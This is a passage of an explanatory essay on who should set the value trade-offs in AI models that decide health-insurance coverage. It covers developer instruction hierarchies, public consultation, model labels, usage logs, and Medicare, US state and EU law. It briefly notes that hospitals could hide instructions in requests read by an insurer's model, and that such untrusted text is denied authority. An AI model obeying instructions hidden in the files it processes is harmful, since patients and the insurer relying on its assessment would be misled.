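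The second table asks whether the shared fund should pay for his rehabilitation at all.

| Setter | Publicity | Relevance | Appeals | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | He could explain his reasons | His need is relevant, but he gains from his own verdict | Other members could not object | Nobody would check him |
| Insurer | It often keeps its criteria secret | Members' costs are relevant, but its profit may also affect the decision | Patients can appeal, though few do | Regulators and courts act slowly |
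| Developer | It may not disclose the ratio in its default | It serves the insurer, not the members | Members have no obvious way to reach it | It answers mainly to the insurer |
| Public body | It can meet in public | It can hear both patients and those who pay | It can allow appeals | The law can bind it, if someone enforces the law |

The public body has the best claim here, because it can meet all four conditions and voters can authorise it. The developer has the weakest claim in both cases. Its default could gain authority from a patient or public body, but only if they chose it knowing what it was.

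Being public is not enough, however. Medicare is a public programme under an elected government, yet its WISeR pilot rewards contractors for refusals, and outsiders know little about how the contractors' systems work. A private insurer that published its threshold, gave reasons for it and let outsiders hear appeals would have a better claim to set it than those contractors do.

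## Dividing control between developers, institutions and individuals

If the stroke patient should decide whether the exercise is worth it to him, and a public body should decide what the shared fund pays for, then no single party can control all the settings of the model that handles his request. Several proposals let each party control some of the settings within *bounds*, which are ranges of permitted settings fixed by someone else.

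### Three tiers of limits

Kirk and colleagues divide control of a personalised language model into three tiers:

| Tier | What it covers | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| One | Outputs that are very likely to be illegal, such as terrorist content or threats of violence | National or international law, which the developer must put into effect |
| Two | Further restrictions and requirements, such as a company's style guide or a rule to present several views on contentious topics | The developer or the deployer |
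| Three | The kinds of answer a user wants | The user, within the limits of the other two tiers |

A policy in a lower tier can't override one in a higher tier, so nobody has to judge which applies when they conflict. An employee could ask for blunter answers but couldn't switch off the company's style guide, and the company couldn't authorise threats of violence. In practice, whoever runs the software that blocks answers still has to decide whether a particular answer breaks a rule.

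The developer and the deployer share the middle tier. If they disagree, the developer will usually prevail, because the deployer can only build on the model it receives. Kirk and colleagues see this as both an opportunity and a threat, since a limit in a widely used model affects every service built on it.

*The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) presents the same tiers as overlapping areas. Users may choose anything the model can do that both the law and the organisation allow. Organisations may set different limits, so one developer might let users align a model with far-left or far-right values while another permits only centrist positions. A user who dislikes one developer's limits can try another developer's model, but the stroke patient can't, because his insurer chose the model.

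The framework's creators acknowledge that it has gaps. It does not specify how organisations should decide what to restrict beyond illegal content. It also relies on companies to act in good faith or on regulators to make them. Anyone with enough skill and computing power can run an openly available model without the limits.

The tiers also leave a gap for insurance coverage decisions, because they mainly concern what a chatbot may write. The legal limits in the top tier cover content such as hate speech, so they don't apply to a 50% approval threshold. Unless lawmakers restrict the threshold, it falls into the middle tier, where the insurer controls it.

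### Which behaviour may vary between users

Gârbacea starts from the kind of behaviour rather than from who controls it. The right-hand column below applies her three categories to the stroke patient.

| Category | Gârbacea's examples | Advice to the stroke patient |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly appropriate to personalise | Style, length, format, level of expertise | Whether to explain his 30% chance in plain words or medical terms |
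| Requires safeguards | Value-laden topics, sensitive content, vulnerable people, emotionally charged situations | Whether six weeks of exhausting exercise are worth it to him |
| Must stay the same for everyone | Factual accuracy, safety-critical information, content that harms other people | The estimate of 30% |

Medical advice does not fit into a single category of this scheme, because one answer can contain all three kinds of behaviour. The safeguards for the middle category are transparency, user control and a way to challenge what the system has learned. A model that advised the patient to decline rehabilitation would have to show him that it had assumed he dislikes intensive treatment, and let him correct that assumption.

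How to handle harm to the user is less clear. Gârbacea's text puts content that could harm users in the universal category, whatever they prefer. If the patient declines rehabilitation and never walks unaided again, one person could call the advice harmful and require the same recommendation for everybody, while another could say it respected his choice. The scheme does not settle who is right, so it leaves open whether his values count at all.

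Coverage decisions are not among the examples, but they seem to belong in the universal category because they affect other people's money and care. An insurer could treat them as "the same for everyone" either by applying one threshold, say a 33% chance of recovery, to every patient or by applying one method to each patient's circumstances. Suppose a recovery is worth four times the cost of a failed course to the stroke patient, but only equal to that cost to a woman who already walks well with a stick. The second approach would set their thresholds at 20% and 50%, so if each had a 30% chance of recovery, he would get the treatment and she would not.

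The second interpretation seems better, because, as in the insurance pool, a fair rule has to account for how much each patient would benefit.

### How developers rank instructions

OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed rules about whose instructions their models should follow. OpenAI's rules are in its Model Spec, while Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets out its rules in what it calls a constitution.

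According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company adopted this order of authority for instructions in September 2025, from highest to lowest: Root, System, Developer, User, Guideline. Nobody can override root-level rules. An insurer that deploys the model gives its instructions at the Developer level, so they outrank instructions from its staff, who are users. Guidelines are defaults, such as those on tone, that are easily overridden.

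OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company has few hard rules and uses them mostly to prevent catastrophic risks, direct physical harm, lawbreaking and attempts to undermine the ranking of whose instructions take priority. Almost everything else is a default. OpenAI's reason is that if it trained models to obey only instructions it considered good for society, it would be judging morality for everyone.

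OpenAI revised the document again on 29 October 2026. The announcement, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), describes five organising values (faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care), new guidance on memory and personalisation, and changes to some defaults. It mentions no change to the order of authority.

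The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to trust Anthropic, deployers and users, roughly in that order. It relies more on the model's own judgement than OpenAI's ranking does. It also protects users from deployers in some ways. For example, Claude should always tell users what it can't help with, so they can look elsewhere. This would help the stroke patient if he asked an insurer's assistant about inpatient rehabilitation, but not if he didn't know to ask.

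| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| A deployer may | Change defaults such as tone, format and point of view | Change or restrict defaults, and widen or narrow what users can change |
| A user may | Change the same defaults where the deployer's instructions allow it | Change defaults within the deployer's limits |
| Neither may | Lift the hard rules | Lift a short list of absolute bans, such as helping to make biological weapons |

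Both companies leave the most important setting in a coverage decision to the insurer. An instruction to value a recovery at no more than the cost of a failed course of treatment would probably break none of OpenAI's hard rules. An earlier version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) told the model to obey users and deployers except in specific categories, such as instructions for self-harm or violence, where it should refuse or give a safer answer.

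The patient also has no rank in a claims system, because the user is the insurer's reviewer. His letter about how much he wants to walk again would reach the model as part of a file. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists "untrusted text" below every other level in an earlier version of the ranking. Denying authority to such text is sensible, since hospitals could otherwise hide instructions in their requests. But rules written to protect users then do little for a patient whose case someone else is processing. Anthropic asks Claude to consider other people's interests too, but doesn't let those people give it instructions.

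Gârbacea would keep factual accuracy the same for everyone, while OpenAI treats truthfulness and objectivity as defaults that an explicit instruction can override. OpenAI argues that requiring an explicit instruction keeps the change visible. This is reasonable when a user asks for a one-sided speech to practise debating, but it is a poor safeguard if an insurer tells a model to take a pessimistic view of rehabilitation, because the patient cannot see the instruction. OpenAI has promised never to use system messages to compromise objectivity on purpose, but the promise covers only its own products, such as ChatGPT.

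A developer can also change what a setting does after someone has chosen it. In January 2026 OpenAI shortened the time that GPT-5.2 spent thinking on its "Standard" and "Light" settings. It accidentally shortened "Extended" too, and people who had chosen that setting got less thinking time for over three weeks, until OpenAI restored the earlier level on 4 February.

Both companies wrote these rules themselves. At OpenAI, any employee can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final version. OpenAI compares the document to a written constitution, but a state's constitution usually binds the government that applies it. thezvi points out that whoever holds the top level of OpenAI's ranking can change the rules below it.

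### Asking the public

Developers have tried to bring other people into this process. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran *Collective Constitutional AI*. They invited about 1,000 Americans to vote on rules for a chatbot and add their own. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic removed duplicates, kept statements with broad support across groups that otherwise disagreed, and rewrote them as principles for training.

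About half of the resulting ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution at the time. A model trained on the public's constitution performed about as well on language and mathematics tests as one trained on Anthropic's, and showed less social bias. This is some evidence that public rules need not make a model worse. The experiment had little direct effect on Anthropic's products, though the company later took a principle about disability from it. Anthropic designed the process and kept the final say.

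A method that keeps only widely supported statements also leaves out disputes, such as participants' disagreement about whether the common good should come before individual liberty. Yet that disagreement is close to the one between a patient and the other members of his insurance pool. *Full-Stack Alignment* adds that some of the statements, such as one that the AI should be fun, are too vague to apply consistently. A principle that AI should be fair would not help anyone choose between thresholds of 20% and 50%.

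It might help to ask people a more specific question, such as how many failed courses they would accept for each recovery. For patients exactly at a 20% threshold, the fund pays for four failed courses for every recovery, compared with one at a 50% threshold. People could answer this question without knowing anything about language models.

OpenAI has also consulted people about its Model Spec. In pilot studies, around 1,000 participants reviewed examples of model behaviour and proposed rules. OpenAI said the studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives but had led to some changes. In its later *Collective alignment* survey, participants ranked answers to sensitive questions and explained their rankings. OpenAI made several changes based on the results in its September 2025 revision. It again decided which suggestions to adopt.

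Exercises of this kind can inform a company's decision, but the companies chose the questions and could ignore the answers. This is a more serious weakness than the number of participants, because a random sample of 1,000 people can estimate the share of a population that holds a view to within about three percentage points.

### The burden of taking part

Even a binding process could favour people who find it easy to participate. Kirk and colleagues warn that giving feedback takes effort and can become unpaid work that benefits the company. Minority groups may have to do more of it because the defaults suit them less well. People without access to the technology would have no influence.

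Coverage settings make this problem worse, because illness takes away the time and energy people need to participate. Someone who has just had a stroke is unlikely to complete an online survey about approval thresholds. If mostly healthy people answer, the results will reflect their values, which can differ from patients'.

Organisers could pay participants, interview patients at home or in hospital, and invite people who have recovered to speak for those who are still ill. These measures would reduce the imbalance but not remove it. People who never take part would still need a good default.

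### Changing the institution as well as the model

A model that follows its instructions perfectly can still produce bad results if the institution giving them has the wrong aims. *Full-Stack Alignment* therefore proposes aligning AI systems and institutions with people's values at the same time. It gives the example of a social media user who wants meaningful connection. The recommendation software measures engagement, the company counts daily active users, and investors look at quarterly revenue, with each measure reflecting less of what the user wanted than the one before.

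Something similar could happen to the stroke patient, who wants to walk to the shops. His doctor records a mobility score, the insurer's model predicts days of care, and a manager sees spending per member. The people involved could end up making the decision without considering his goal, even if none of them dislikes him.

The paper attributes such failures to incentives that distort values, shared goals that people find hard to express, and democratic processes that react too slowly. It proposes "thick models of value", which record why something matters to a person and how it relates to their other values. In one method, an interviewer asks what people would attend to in a difficult choice. For example, participants considered how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl considering an abortion. The method is meant to identify the concerns behind their answers, such as compassion, instead of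 recording slogans for or against abortion.

The diagnosis applies well to insurers. If a contractor earns money by refusing coverage, a more obedient model will only help it refuse more efficiently. But the remedy is still mostly theoretical, as the paper acknowledges, and an insurer with a detailed record of why patients want to walk could still refuse to pay. Changing how the insurer earns its money would probably improve coverage decisions more than giving its model a richer description of patients.

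### Dividing one coverage request

If a public body sets wide bounds on an insurer's choice of settings, the insurer may still be free to decide a particular case either way, as the stroke patient's request shows. Suppose the public body requires insurers to count a recovery as worth between two and five times the cost of a failed course. The threshold rule gives a threshold of about 33% for a ratio of 2 and about 17% for a ratio of 5. The patient's chance of success is 30%, so an insurer will refuse him if it chooses 2 and approve him if it chooses 5.

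If the permitted range were 3 to 5, the thresholds would run from about 17% to 25%, and he would get his rehabilitation whichever value the insurer chose. The insurer's choice would affect only patients whose chances fell between those thresholds.

There is a good case for setting the ratio within the range by the patient's own view of what recovery is worth. The insurer has a reason to pick the lowest ratio, because that saves it money. Patients might exaggerate, but the range limits how much they could gain by it. If a patient claimed that a recovery was worth 99 failed courses, the system would count it as 5, the top of the range. The public body would have to make sure that the fund could cover the cost even if everyone asked for the maximum, and set a default for patients who gave no answer.

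One reasonable division would look like this:

| Party | Settings it would hold | Limits on its choice |
|---|---|---|
| Public body | The range of ratios, the default and which costs count | The law and the fund's budget |
| Developer | The model's general training and its defaults on matters such as style | It may not add a ratio of its own |
| Insurer | Which model to use, which cases go to reviewers and how long they get | It may not change the ratio or reward refusals |
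| Doctor | Which clinical facts go into the request | The facts must be accurate |
| Patient | How much a recovery is worth to him, and whether to accept treatment | The range applies to what the fund pays, but not to his right to refuse |

A single ranking from the law down to the user doesn't fit this division, because whose view prevails depends on the decision. The public range overrides the patient's preference when he asks the fund to pay for a treatment, but if he changes his mind after the fund has agreed, he can refuse the treatment whatever anyone else thinks.

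The insurer could still regain control without changing the ratio, by choosing a model that estimates the patient's chance of recovery at 15%, below even the most generous threshold. Someone independent would therefore have to compare the model's estimates with past patients' outcomes. About 15% of the patients given a 15% chance should have recovered. This check also requires results from patients below the threshold, so the fund would have to pay for some of them to be treated, perhaps chosen at random, to find out whether the model's estimates for them were too low.

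## Disclosure, appeal and law

Dividing control of a coverage model works only if outsiders can find out what each party chose. The stroke patient's insurer could promise to count a recovery as worth three failed courses of treatment, then run a model that counts it as worth one. Outsiders could discover this from labels before anyone used the model, from records during use, or through appeals after a refusal. The law requires only some of these checks.

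### Labels before use

*The Missing Dimension in Clinical AI* (NEJM AI, 2026), by a group led by Isaac Kohane, proposed a "Values In the Model" (VIM) label for medical AI tools. The label would describe how a tool tends to resolve conflicts between values, for example whether it leans towards aggressive treatment or puts a patient's autonomy ahead of preventing harm. The paper came out of RAISE, a project on responsible AI in health care, according to the University of Minnesota Consortium's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?*.

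The proposal gives the example of a 60-year-old man with lower back pain. A tool tuned by a hospital that charges for each service recommends an MRI scan, which could rule out a rare but serious condition and would also earn the hospital money. A tool tuned by an insurer recommends waiting and physiotherapy. A doctor could defend either recommendation on medical grounds, so the patient couldn't tell from the advice alone that a financial interest had influenced it.

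Developers would supply part of the label by declaring any viewpoint they had built in, such as training that favours more interventions. Independent testers would supply the rest by running the tool on a library of cases in which values conflict. This testing is necessary because a developer may not know which values its model favours. As Basu explains, the label would also separate *allocative* values, which concern resources and business models, from values in the care of individuals, such as tolerance of risk. A tool could follow the stroke patient's wishes closely when advising him and still be strict about what the insurer should pay for.

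One of the proposal's cases concerns a young woman in hospital with heart complications from anorexia. She refuses supplements by mouth and has not eaten more over the past 24 hours, but her weight has been stable since admission. Her doctors must decide whether to insert a feeding tube against her will. Among clinicians, 47% prioritised protecting her autonomy and 53% prioritised preventing imminent harm. Fourteen language models also disagreed, with answers ranging from forcing treatment to respecting her refusal or watching and waiting. Some answers mentioned legal liability.

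A label that scored models by their agreement with the majority would be misleading here. It would show a model that respected her refusal as out of line with clinicians, although nearly half of them agreed with it. Reporting that 47% of clinicians made the same choice would be more informative, but it takes a sample of more than 1,000 people to distinguish a 47–53 split from an even one with reasonable confidence.

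### Collecting decisions for comparison

The 50 dilemmas in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* show how much work it takes to build a library of test cases. A language model drafted each case from a real one in the medical literature. Two physicians then reviewed each draft, the second without knowing the first one's verdict. They considered 110 drafts, rejected 60 and edited almost half of those they kept. Every case has two reasonable options and no obvious compromise, so either choice sacrifices something. A panel of 25 physicians then answered online without seeing one another's decisions. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of the panel chose the same option.

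The panel had only 25 people, so each percentage has a margin of error of up to about 20 points, and it included no patients. The VIM proposal would add patients, insurers, healthcare leaders, ethicists and others, and report separately how closely a tool matched each group. *The Human Values Project* (Kohane, 2025) calls for an international effort to collect such decisions from lay people and professionals, including both what they decide and what they think they ought to decide. According to Harvard Magazine, Kohane wants to compare models with decisions made in places as different as rural India and Chinese and American cities, and thinks developers should adjust models to local values.

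Taking the decisions from existing health records would be cheaper, but records reflect doctors' incentives as well as their judgement. A hospital that earned money from scans would therefore appear to value scans. New test cases avoid this problem, though they can't determine which group a coverage tool ought to match.

The tests must also use the tool as the insurer has set it up, because a label based only on the underlying model would not reflect the insurer's settings. In the study of 50 dilemmas, the models answered as an experienced physician advising a patient. Telling a model to act as an insurer's reviewer could produce very different answers, as it did in the growth-hormone case.

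Somebody would also have to maintain the labels. Developers may train new models on well-known test cases, so the cases in the library would need to be replaced regularly. Basu reports that the RAISE group found no existing organisation that combined the necessary expertise in AI, medicine and ethics.

### What a label can tell a patient who cannot choose the tool

VIM labels are modelled on food nutrition labels, which help shoppers partly because they can decide not to buy the product. The stroke patient can't replace his insurer's model, though he could use a label when choosing next year's plan if insurers had to publish it. A label would be more useful to people who choose on behalf of others, such as a hospital buying software, an employer comparing health plans or a regulator deciding which insurer to inspect.

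The label might also help him appeal, but only if it were specific. "Tends to conserve resources" could describe an insurer with a threshold of 35% or 60%. If the label stated that the tool approves rehabilitation when the chance of success is at least 50%, he could compare this with his own 30%. He could also object to the ratio behind the threshold. The threshold would be the most useful information on a coverage tool's label.

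### Records during use

A label describes how a tool behaved in testing. To find out how it handled a particular request, an investigator needs a record made at the time. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard format for these records called MedLog, based on the logs that computer systems already keep of important events. Software would create a record with nine fields each time someone used a model. The right-hand column below applies these fields to the stroke patient.

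| Field | What it might contain |
|---|---|
| Header | The time and an identifier for the record |
| Model | The model's version and any changes made to it at the time of use |
| User | The program that called the model and, where possible, the reviewer behind it |
| Target | His claim number |
| Inputs | His medical file and the insurer's instructions |
| Internal artefacts (optional) | Documents the model looked up and its uncertainty |
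| Outputs | The 30% estimate and a recommendation to refuse |
| Outcomes | Whether he received rehabilitation and walked again |
| Feedback | The reviewer's comments |

Noori and colleagues tested MedLog in Switzerland, Vietnam and the United States. At a hospital in Bern, it recorded alarms from a program that predicts when intensive care patients will deteriorate. Doctors had complained of frequent alarms just after admission, and the records showed that 16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour. The hospital then stopped sending doctors alarms from that hour.

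The records also revealed a fault that the doctors could not have seen. The program's estimate of a patient's risk fell as the latest laboratory results got older, even for patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. An insurer's model could make a similar mistake if missing test results lowered its estimate of a patient's chance of recovery. People would be unlikely to discover this from a single refusal, but they might see a pattern across thousands of records.

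Stopping the first-hour alerts was also a change of settings that affected patients. MedLog can record the instructions a model received, but it has no specific field for who wrote them, who chose a threshold or why. Recording this would require a separate log, with an entry for each change giving the old and new values, the date, the reason and the person who approved it. This log would be tiny compared with MedLog, which produced 2.9 million records in 244 days at its New York site. It would also have cleared up much of the confusion in the invented case where nobody seemed responsible for leaving the model's equal weights unchanged.

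MedLog lets organisations save space by keeping only a sample of some records and deleting others after a time. A sample is enough to check how a model performs on average, but it doesn't help a patient whose record is missing. An insurer should therefore keep the full record of every refusal, at least until the patient can no longer appeal.

### Testing an updated model

MedLog allows for more detailed records after a major update. An insurer that retests an updated model on past requests should also compare the old and new versions' answers patient by patient. Suppose that out of 10,000 requests, the new version refuses 300 that the old one approved and approves 300 that the old one refused. The approval rate would stay the same, but 600 patients would get a different answer. If most of the new refusals were for stroke patients, the overall approval rate wouldn't show it.

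An outside auditor would ideally test the model on some cases that neither the insurer nor the developer had seen. Otherwise, either could adjust the model to do well on the test.

### Reasons, human review and appeals

After a refusal, the stroke patient first needs to know the reason. "Not medically necessary" gives him little to argue with. If the insurer wrote that it had estimated a 30% chance of success and required 50%, he could send evidence that his chance was higher, or argue that the requirement was too strict. Since January 2026, a CMS rule on prior authorisation has required Medicare Advantage insurers to give a specific reason when they refuse a service. The rule doesn't cover drugs, for which CMS proposed a separate rule in April 2026.

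Medicare's regulations require a physician or another suitably qualified professional to review a refusal on grounds of medical necessity before the insurer issues it. In principle, every such refusal gets this review, so counting reviews is not very informative. It would be more useful to know how often reviewers overrule the software, but the published refusal rates don't show this.

If the patient appeals, the insurer must have someone who wasn't involved in the first decision reconsider it. If the insurer still refuses, it must automatically send the case to an independent reviewer under contract to CMS. Few refusals get that far, because most patients don't appeal, and insurers usually reverse the refusal when patients do. At the appeal and reversal rates for nursing facilities, about nine in every 1,000 refusals would reach the independent reviewer.

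The high reversal rate helps patients who appeal, but it also means insurers rarely have to defend a refusal to an outsider. An insurer could keep a threshold that is too strict, give in whenever somebody appeals and save money on everyone else. Independent review would reveal more if the reviewer also examined a random sample of refusals that patients did not appeal.

Patients have a stronger position when an insurer stops paying for nursing facility care that has already begun. They can go straight to an independent reviewer. The insurer must then prove that ending coverage is correct and give a detailed explanation, according to CMS's *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements* (2024). The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is evenly balanced, because the patient then wins.

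CMS rules for 2026 make clear that patients can appeal against an adverse coverage decision no matter when the insurer makes it, and that the insurer must notify both the patient and the provider. SGO, a society of cancer specialists, describes both changes in its *MA Part D Plan Year 2026 final rule summary* (2025). The changes help patients challenge decisions, but they don't require an insurer to change its model.

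### Medicare Advantage law

The main federal regulation on these coverage decisions, 42 CFR 422.101, governs some settings as well as individual decisions. It doesn't mention AI, but it applies whatever tools an insurer uses. Insurers must follow traditional Medicare's coverage criteria. They may add their own criteria only where Medicare's are not fully established, and they must publish those additions with the evidence and reasons for them. An insurer that adds a criterion to interpret a general provision must also show that the criterion's clinical benefits are highly likely to outweigh any clinical harms, including harm from delayed or reduced care.

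This could help the stroke patient considerably. Medicare's criteria for inpatient rehabilitation, in 42 CFR 412.622, require a reasonable expectation that the patient will benefit significantly from intensive therapy, but they set no percentage. A 50% threshold would therefore seem to be an additional criterion, which the insurer would have to publish and defend. The insurer would also find it hard to defend the threshold on grounds of cost, because saving money isn't a clinical benefit. The regulation appears stricter here than Daniels and Sabin's conditions, which would let an insurer cite the cost to other members.

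CMS's 2024 memo applies the regulation to AI. Software may assist with a decision, but the insurer must base that decision on the patient's own history, the doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. A predicted length of stay can't by itself justify ending care, so someone must first reassess the patient. Software also must not apply unpublished criteria or gradually change the published ones.

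The requirement to consider individual circumstances is less clear than it looks, because any estimate of the stroke patient's chance of success depends partly on what happened to other people. CMS objects to using a large dataset *instead of* the patient's own information, so a model that used his walking test and medical history might comply, while one that applied the average for all stroke patients would not. The requirement also doesn't set how high the predicted chance of success has to be.

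The ban on unpublished criteria comes closest to prohibiting a hidden ratio. But it is hard to prove that such a ratio exists, because an insurer that relies on a role instruction may have no written threshold to publish. CMS could infer the threshold only if the insurer kept the model's probability estimates.

CMS proposed specific guardrails for AI in its regulations for 2026 but did not finalise them (CMS, 2025). According to the American Society of Hematology, it also left out proposals on how insurers apply their internal coverage criteria. The memo therefore remains an explanation of general rules, and CMS could revise it more easily than a regulation.

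The regulations change every year. KFF's *Changes to the Medicare Advantage Program Enhance Some Consumer Protections* (2026) reports that the 2027 rule strengthened some protections for patients and removed others. CMS published its proposals for 2028 on 20 November 2026 and is taking comments until 19 January 2027. McDermott Will & Schulte's *A Tale Of Two Quality Programs* (2026) identifies the main changes as new quality ratings, different rules on brokers' pay and later checks on insurers' networks of doctors.

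### State laws

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, goes further than the federal regulation by naming AI. Under section 1367.01 of the state's Health and Safety Code, a tool that insurers use to judge medical necessity must consider the patient's own clinical circumstances and may not rely solely on group data. It must not discriminate, and insurers must periodically review its performance and let the state inspect it. These duties affect the choice of settings. Under the law, only a physician or another competent licensed professional may refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity.

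Other states have chosen different points at which to intervene:

| State law | Main requirement | What it governs |
|---|---|---|
| Texas SB 815 (2025) | An automated system may not make a refusal "wholly or partly", and the state may audit its use | Mainly the decision |
| Arizona HB 2175 (2025) | A medical director must review refusals personally and use independent judgement | The decision |
| Maryland HB 820 (2025) | Insurers must review a tool's performance at least every quarter | The tool and its settings |

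The Texas wording may be the strictest, because if a reviewer refused care over a low score, the software would arguably have made part of the decision. The Arizona law addresses doctors who sign refusals without thinking, but it may be hard to prove that a doctor who agreed with the software did not use independent judgement.

None of these laws would do much for the stroke patient, because federal law overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage plans. State insurance laws also generally don't apply to employers that pay for their workers' care directly instead of buying insurance. Two neighbours who have the same illness and are refused the same care could therefore have quite different legal protection.

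### European law

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract and decisions to which the person has explicitly consented. In those cases, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. The exceptions are narrower for decisions based on health data.

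An insurer might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The same reasoning could apply to a contractor that predicts how many days of rehabilitation a patient needs. But if a qualified person genuinely reconsiders every case, Article 22 does not limit the threshold.

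Article 15 may be more useful for discovering a setting, because it entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions that Article 22 covers. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the court held that a company must explain how it actually used a person's data, and that providing a complicated formula is not enough. It suggested showing how different data would have changed the result. A European patient who learned this way that a 50% chance would have been sufficient could work out the insurer's ratio, even if the insurer had never written it down.

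The EU's AI Act regulates systems more directly, but its insurance category is narrow. Point 5(c) of Annex III classifies AI for "risk assessment and pricing" in life and health insurance as high-risk. It doesn't mention claims, so a private insurer's model for approving treatment appears to fall outside it. Point 5(a) covers systems that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to grant or withdraw essential public benefits, including health care. A model that decides claims could therefore count as high-risk at a public health fund but not at a private insurer, although a refusal would affect the patient the same way.

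For high-risk systems, the act requires developers to manage risks, enable automatic logging and make human oversight possible. People affected can also ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision. These duties cover a system's design and some of its settings, but they don't specify how much a recovery should count. They were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the categories in Annex III. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect in July.

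### What these rules do not reach

None of these laws sets the ratio between the value of a recovery and the cost of a failed course of treatment. Medicare's "reasonable expectation" comes closest, but a doctor could in good faith interpret it as a 20% chance and an insurer as a 50% chance. The ratio would become a legal question only if a public body chose a range for it, as it would under the division of control proposed earlier.

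The American laws concentrate on refusals and mostly leave automatic approvals alone, which seems sensible because few patients object to being approved. But a stroke patient waiting for a reviewer could lose valuable rehabilitation time without being refused. Deadlines for decisions limit the delay but don't govern who has to wait.

The laws also barely address the developer of a general language model whose defaults an insurer leaves unchanged. The American rules apply to insurers and the companies that review coverage requests for them. The AI Act places duties on developers, but a private insurer's claims model appears to be outside its high-risk categories. Rules on coverage decisions don't apply to a health assistant that never mentions inpatient rehabilitation.

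Suppose an independent reviewer decides that the stroke patient's 30% chance was enough. The insurer must then pay for his care, but neither the Medicare regulation nor the state laws described here expressly require it to look for other patients it refused with chances between 30% and 50%. With complete records, the insurer could find them in minutes and reopen their cases. If a rule required this, one patient's successful appeal would also correct the threshold for people too ill to appeal themselves.
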